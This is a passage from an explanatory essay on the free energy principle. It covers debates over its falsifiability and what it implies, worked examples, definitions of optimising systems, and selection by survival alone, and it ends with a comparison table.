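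In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022, revised June 2025) reply to the whole group of critics. They distinguish the scientist's model, a joint probability density over internal, boundary and external states, from the belief that the model assigns to the internal states. They argue that because the mathematics keeps these separate, using it does not confuse the map with the territory. They also stress that the inference is only an "as if" description.

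This answers the charge of confusion well, but it leaves little for the critics to oppose. Ramstead and colleagues allow that anything coupled to something else holds a model of it in a "very trivial sense", because its state provides an estimate of the other thing's state. In that sense the wall holds a model of the weather, and Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to descriptions of that kind.

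In the same paper, Ramstead and colleagues make the stronger claim that an object with a bad model of its surroundings will probably move into uncharacteristic states and so cease to exist, like a fish out of water. This does not follow. It may be true of fish, but the bead on springs went on jiggling as before after its "belief" became wrong.

### The tautology dispute

According to Colombo and Wright, in *First principles in the life sciences*, writers have called the free energy principle a postulate, a natural law, an imperative and an unfalsifiable principle. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain, argues in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the principle is an unfalsifiable tautology.

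Defenders of the free energy principle hardly dispute that it is unfalsifiable. A review in Da Costa's thesis calls it "so simple that it is (almost) tautological". Ramstead and colleagues regard trying to falsify it as a category error, like trying to falsify calculus. The critical paper *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the principle "fundamentally unscientific" because it can't be falsified.

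Byrnes argues that every mathematical theorem is unfalsifiable once proved, but that some are still very useful. Noether's theorem, for example, connects symmetries with conserved quantities. It implies that if the laws of physics are the same in every direction, an undisturbed molecule in space keeps its angular momentum. A physicist who tries to prove this without the theorem ends up repeating most of the theorem's proof. Other theorems are trivia that never come up unless someone mentions them. Byrnes puts the free energy principle with the trivia, because every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it.

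He illustrates this with puzzles about thermostats. Suppose two thermostats, set to 19 °C and 21 °C, control one heater, which runs only when both call for heat. The heater stops once the room passes 19 °C, so the room stays near that temperature. If either thermostat can start the heater by itself, the room stays near 21 °C. Anyone who thinks of thermostats as switches can work this out quickly. It is much harder for someone who thinks of each thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making its prediction come true, because one of the two predictions is always wrong.

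Byrnes also offers a test for claims that the principle implies a particular behaviour. If a simple imaginary thing could keep itself intact without the behaviour, the claim is false. For example, a microbe in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to learn and could still stay alive, so staying alive doesn't require organisms to learn about their environments.

### Comparisons with least action and evolution

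Defenders often compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in mechanics, which physicists value even though it doesn't teach anyone to throw a ball. In *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Beren Millidge imagines a rival "Principle of Prime Action", according to which the action of every motion is a prime number. This is also unfalsifiable, because adding a constant to the Lagrangian (the function whose integral over time is the action) changes the action but not the equations of motion. If a two-second motion has an action of 6.2, for example, adding 0.4 to the Lagrangian raises the action to 7. Least action is still the better principle, because it yields simple Lagrangians for simple systems. Millidge concludes that one can compare unfalsifiable principles by how economically they describe the world.

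By that standard, least action has an advantage that comparing it with the free energy principle tends to hide. A physicist can write down a ball's Lagrangian from its mass and the strength of gravity, both measured in other experiments, and then predict that a ball thrown upwards at 10 metres a second will rise about 5.1 metres, even if nobody has made that throw. The corresponding function for an organism is its surprisal, which scientists usually have to work out by watching the organism. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this function is often far from trivial and that it does "most of the heavy lifting".

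Ramstead and colleagues nevertheless call the resulting model optimal, since it is equivalent to maximising entropy under constraints. A model can be optimal in this sense and still be inaccurate. If a gambler knows only that a die's average score is 3.5, the distribution with the highest entropy gives each face a probability of one sixth, which is the best use of what the gambler knows. But if the die is loaded so that it shows only ones and sixes, equally often, its average is still 3.5 and the optimal model is badly wrong. Ramstead and colleagues accept this limitation and attribute such failures to the constraints.

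The philosopher Jakob Hohwy prefers to compare the free energy principle with evolution. In *A preposterous principle?*, he answers the objection that a principle about everything organisms do is too ambitious to be credible. He points out that the theory of evolution is equally ambitious, and it is true. He adds that such theories can't be true in only some places. If biologists had incontrovertible evidence that evolution did not explain the eight eyes of spiders, most people would begin to doubt it everywhere. Similarly, he argues, it would be too great a coincidence if two separate explanations accounted for an organism's ability to stay in its expected states. Hohwy concedes that there is far less evidence for the free energy principle than for evolution.

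The comparison answers the complaint about ambition, but evolutionary theory makes claims that could have been false. It requires organisms to vary, to inherit some of the variation and to reproduce at different rates because of it, and biologists have checked each of these. The argument from coincidence is also weak because it applies only to explanations that compete. The springs fully account for the motion of the right-hand bead, which also descends its variational free energy. The two accounts agree because they describe the same forces.

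Hohwy asks whether some brain regions work in a way unrelated to passing on prediction errors, a question that experiments could settle. Finding such regions would count against his theory of the brain, but the steady-state identity would still be true.

Roman Leventov answers Byrnes point by point in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He values the principle as a general vocabulary for classifying narrower theories, including theories of AI systems whose design nobody knows yet. He also thinks ordinary control theory becomes an incomplete guide when the system is a brain, which grows and learns, rather than an engineered machine.

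However, Leventov prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it, which is a large concession on whether persistence implies optimisation. In the path version of the principle, an internal path encodes beliefs about the surroundings over the same period. An agent also needs beliefs about the future, or preferences, and something that makes it act on them. Active inference adds these as assumptions, and Leventov writes that much of the literature "papers over" the transition from the principle to active inference. If he is right, the step from persisting to pursuing a goal is an assumption.

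### Evidence about particular models

If the principle is compatible with every possible observation, no experiment can refute or confirm it, because an observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, accordingly treats the principle as a modelling framework and thinks that both its supporters and its critics have largely misjudged it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) similarly describes the principle as a mathematical construct for which falsifiability is not a clear goal, but it describes active inference as a falsifiable theory that researchers have begun to test against rivals.

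The moth that could fly straight to a flower or take an informative detour shows what such a test might look like. The detour had an expected free energy of 1.61, against 2 for the direct route, because it revealed which flower had nectar. If an experimenter now fills both flowers every day, the detour reveals nothing, and its expected free energy rises to 2.3 with the other values unchanged. A moth that has learned about the change should fly straight. If it keeps taking the detour, the model is wrong about moths, provided the modeller set the values beforehand and does not adjust them to fit the result.

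Researchers can also compare a model's predictions with a rival's. Byrnes imagines a lizard that learns by reward to seek warmth when cold and shade when hot, and thinks it perverse to describe the lizard as predicting a constant body temperature. Leventov replies that testing which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour is normal scientific work. If one model typically gave a probability of 0.70 to what the lizard did next, and another gave 0.65, the likelihood ratio after 100 choices would be about 1,650 to one in favour of the first model.

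But Leventov also argues that active inference includes a form of reward learning as a special case. Evidence favouring reward learning would then refute only a particular active inference model, not the general theory. If the evidence instead favoured active inference, it would show how lizards choose, but that finding would not depend on whether they survive.

Byrnes also objects that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. A modeller can allow for this by giving preferences their own probability density, separate from the one that describes how a person usually lives. The prisoner's preferred states then need not include being in his cell. But the modeller must get that density from another source, and can no longer infer what the prisoner wants from how he persists.

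Leventov cites the DishBrain experiment, which Brett Kagan and colleagues published in 2022, in favour of active inference. They grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of Pong. The electrodes gave a predictable stimulus when the neurons' activity moved the paddle to the ball, and an unpredictable one when the paddle missed. The cultures appeared to learn within five minutes, and the controls did not. Leventov thinks the result is hard to make sense of without active inference, according to which neurons should act to avoid unpredictable input.

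A commenter on Leventov's reply thought that the cultures were "only very slightly better", and saw no way to rule out that the neurons had some property that implements reward learning. Ashby's 1947 argument suggests another possibility. If an irregular burst disrupts the preceding pattern of activity and a regular pulse leaves it alone, patterns that hit the ball will tend to survive while the others keep changing, so the cultures would improve without predicting anything. An experimenter could separate these explanations by following every miss with the same burst, as disruptive as the irregular ones but entirely predictable. Active inference implies that the improvement should shrink as the burst becomes familiar, whereas disruption would work as well as before.

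### Definitions that a system can fail

"Optimises" says more than "persists" only if some things persist without optimising. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed along the way.

Optimising in Flint's sense and persisting are independent. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. A common method averages the guess with two divided by the guess. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.417, then 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 halfway through, the next values are 1.833, 1.462, 1.415 and 1.414. The program fits Flint's definition because it still reaches its target after being disturbed, even if it stops running a moment later. A boulder on level ground may last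 for a million years, but if someone rolls it ten metres it stays there, so it has no target position.

The result depends on which disturbances one tries. Cooling the room would distinguish the bath with a thermostat from the one without, but adding hot water would not, because both baths would return to 37 °C.

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argues that identifying an optimiser requires looking at what happens inside an object as well as at its behaviour. If an object counted as an optimiser whenever some outcome was better achieved with it than without it, a bottle cap would optimise for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would spill without the cap. Filan's liver would optimise for money in his bank account, because he would earn less without a liver. Flint's definition excludes the cap, because spilled water does not return to the bottle, but it still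 includes a marble in a bowl. To exclude the marble as well, a definition has to require a mechanism, as Filan suggests and as optimising by regulation does.

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor set a stricter standard for when a system's internal states can consistently be read as beliefs. Whenever the system receives a signal that its current belief allows for, it must move to a state whose assigned belief is exactly the one Bayes's rule gives.

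Suppose a counter goes up by one for each red ball it registers and down by one for each blue ball. One can read it as a reasoner working out whether the balls come from a bag that is two thirds red or one that is one third red. Each red ball doubles the odds in favour of the redder bag and each blue ball halves them, so a count of 3 stands for odds of 8 to 1. Every step of the counter agrees with Bayes's rule. If the counter sticks at 3, this reading fails, because another red ball should have raised the odds to 16 to 1.

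The synchronisation map only had to match the average internal state with the current state of the boundary. The consistency condition also governs how beliefs change, but it does not require them to be true. If the balls come from a third bag, the counter's beliefs are mistaken, but the reading remains consistent without any relabelling. Any system trivially satisfies the condition if one assigns the same belief to every internal state and assumes that signals carry no information. A claim that a system reasons therefore needs a reading that is informative as well as consistent.

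### Selection by survival alone

Persistence alone can produce the appearance of design. Suppose a landscape starts with 1,000 objects that have a half-life of one year and 1,000 that have a half-life of ten. After ten years, about one of the short-lived objects and about 500 of the long-lived ones remain. The average half-life has risen from 5.5 years to nearly 10, although no object has improved and half of the remaining ones will be gone after another ten years. Someone who came across them might still think that a craftsman had made them to last.

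The biologist W. Ford Doolittle argued in *Natural selection through survival alone, and the possibility of Gaia* (2014) that survival alone counts as a kind of natural selection, because traits that help things survive become more common among the survivors, even if the things neither compete nor reproduce. He applied the idea to Gaia, the hypothesis that life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable. Critics had objected that a biosphere can't evolve by natural selection because it has no offspring. Doolittle replied that it might have been selected by surviving.

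Survival alone is weak evidence of regulation. Suppose 1,000 planets have life but no means of regulating their climates, and each has a one per cent chance of staying habitable long enough for observers to evolve. About ten will stay habitable by luck, and their observers will all find a long record of habitability.

Reproduction with variation allows selection to produce combinations of features that no object had at the start. Suppose that durability depends on 20 features, and that each object has each feature with a probability of one half. Only about one object in a million has all 20, and the best of 1,000 will usually have 16 or 17. Survival alone can at best preserve that object. If the objects also copy themselves, and one copy in ten differs from its parent in one randomly chosen feature, then about 15 of every 1,000 copies of an object with 17 features will have 18. These last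 longer and leave more copies, some of which have 19.

Reproduction also lets selection favour individuals that soon die, so long as their lineages grow. A hornworm moth, for example, lives for a few weeks as an adult, which is long enough to lay eggs. A population of objects that have a half-life of one year and copy themselves twice a year on average will grow nearly 500,000-fold in ten years. If the objects instead have a half-life of ten years and copy themselves on average once in ten years, the population will grow by only 36 per cent over the same period.

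A system can also regulate something without helping itself persist. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room but does not stop its own contacts from rusting. A bacterium regulates some of the conditions its survival depends on, and it can do so because its ancestors reproduced with variation. The table applies the three senses of "optimises" to a thermostat, a bacterium, a rock and a candle flame.

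| | By description | By selection | By regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes: it rolls towards lower gravitational energy | By survival alone: softer rocks wore away | No: on level ground it stays wherever someone leaves it |
| Flame | Yes, if its size and heat settle into a stationary density with a slope | By survival alone: flames short of wax or air went out | No: with less air it settles at a smaller size |
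| Thermostat | Yes: the room's temperature drifts down its own surprisal | Yes, through its makers, who dropped designs that worked less well | Yes, but of the room: the correction stops if someone disconnects the sensor |
| Bacterium | Approximately, while its conditions stay steady | Yes, through reproduction with inherited variation | Yes: mutants without its response to heat damage fail at temperatures that normal cells tolerate |
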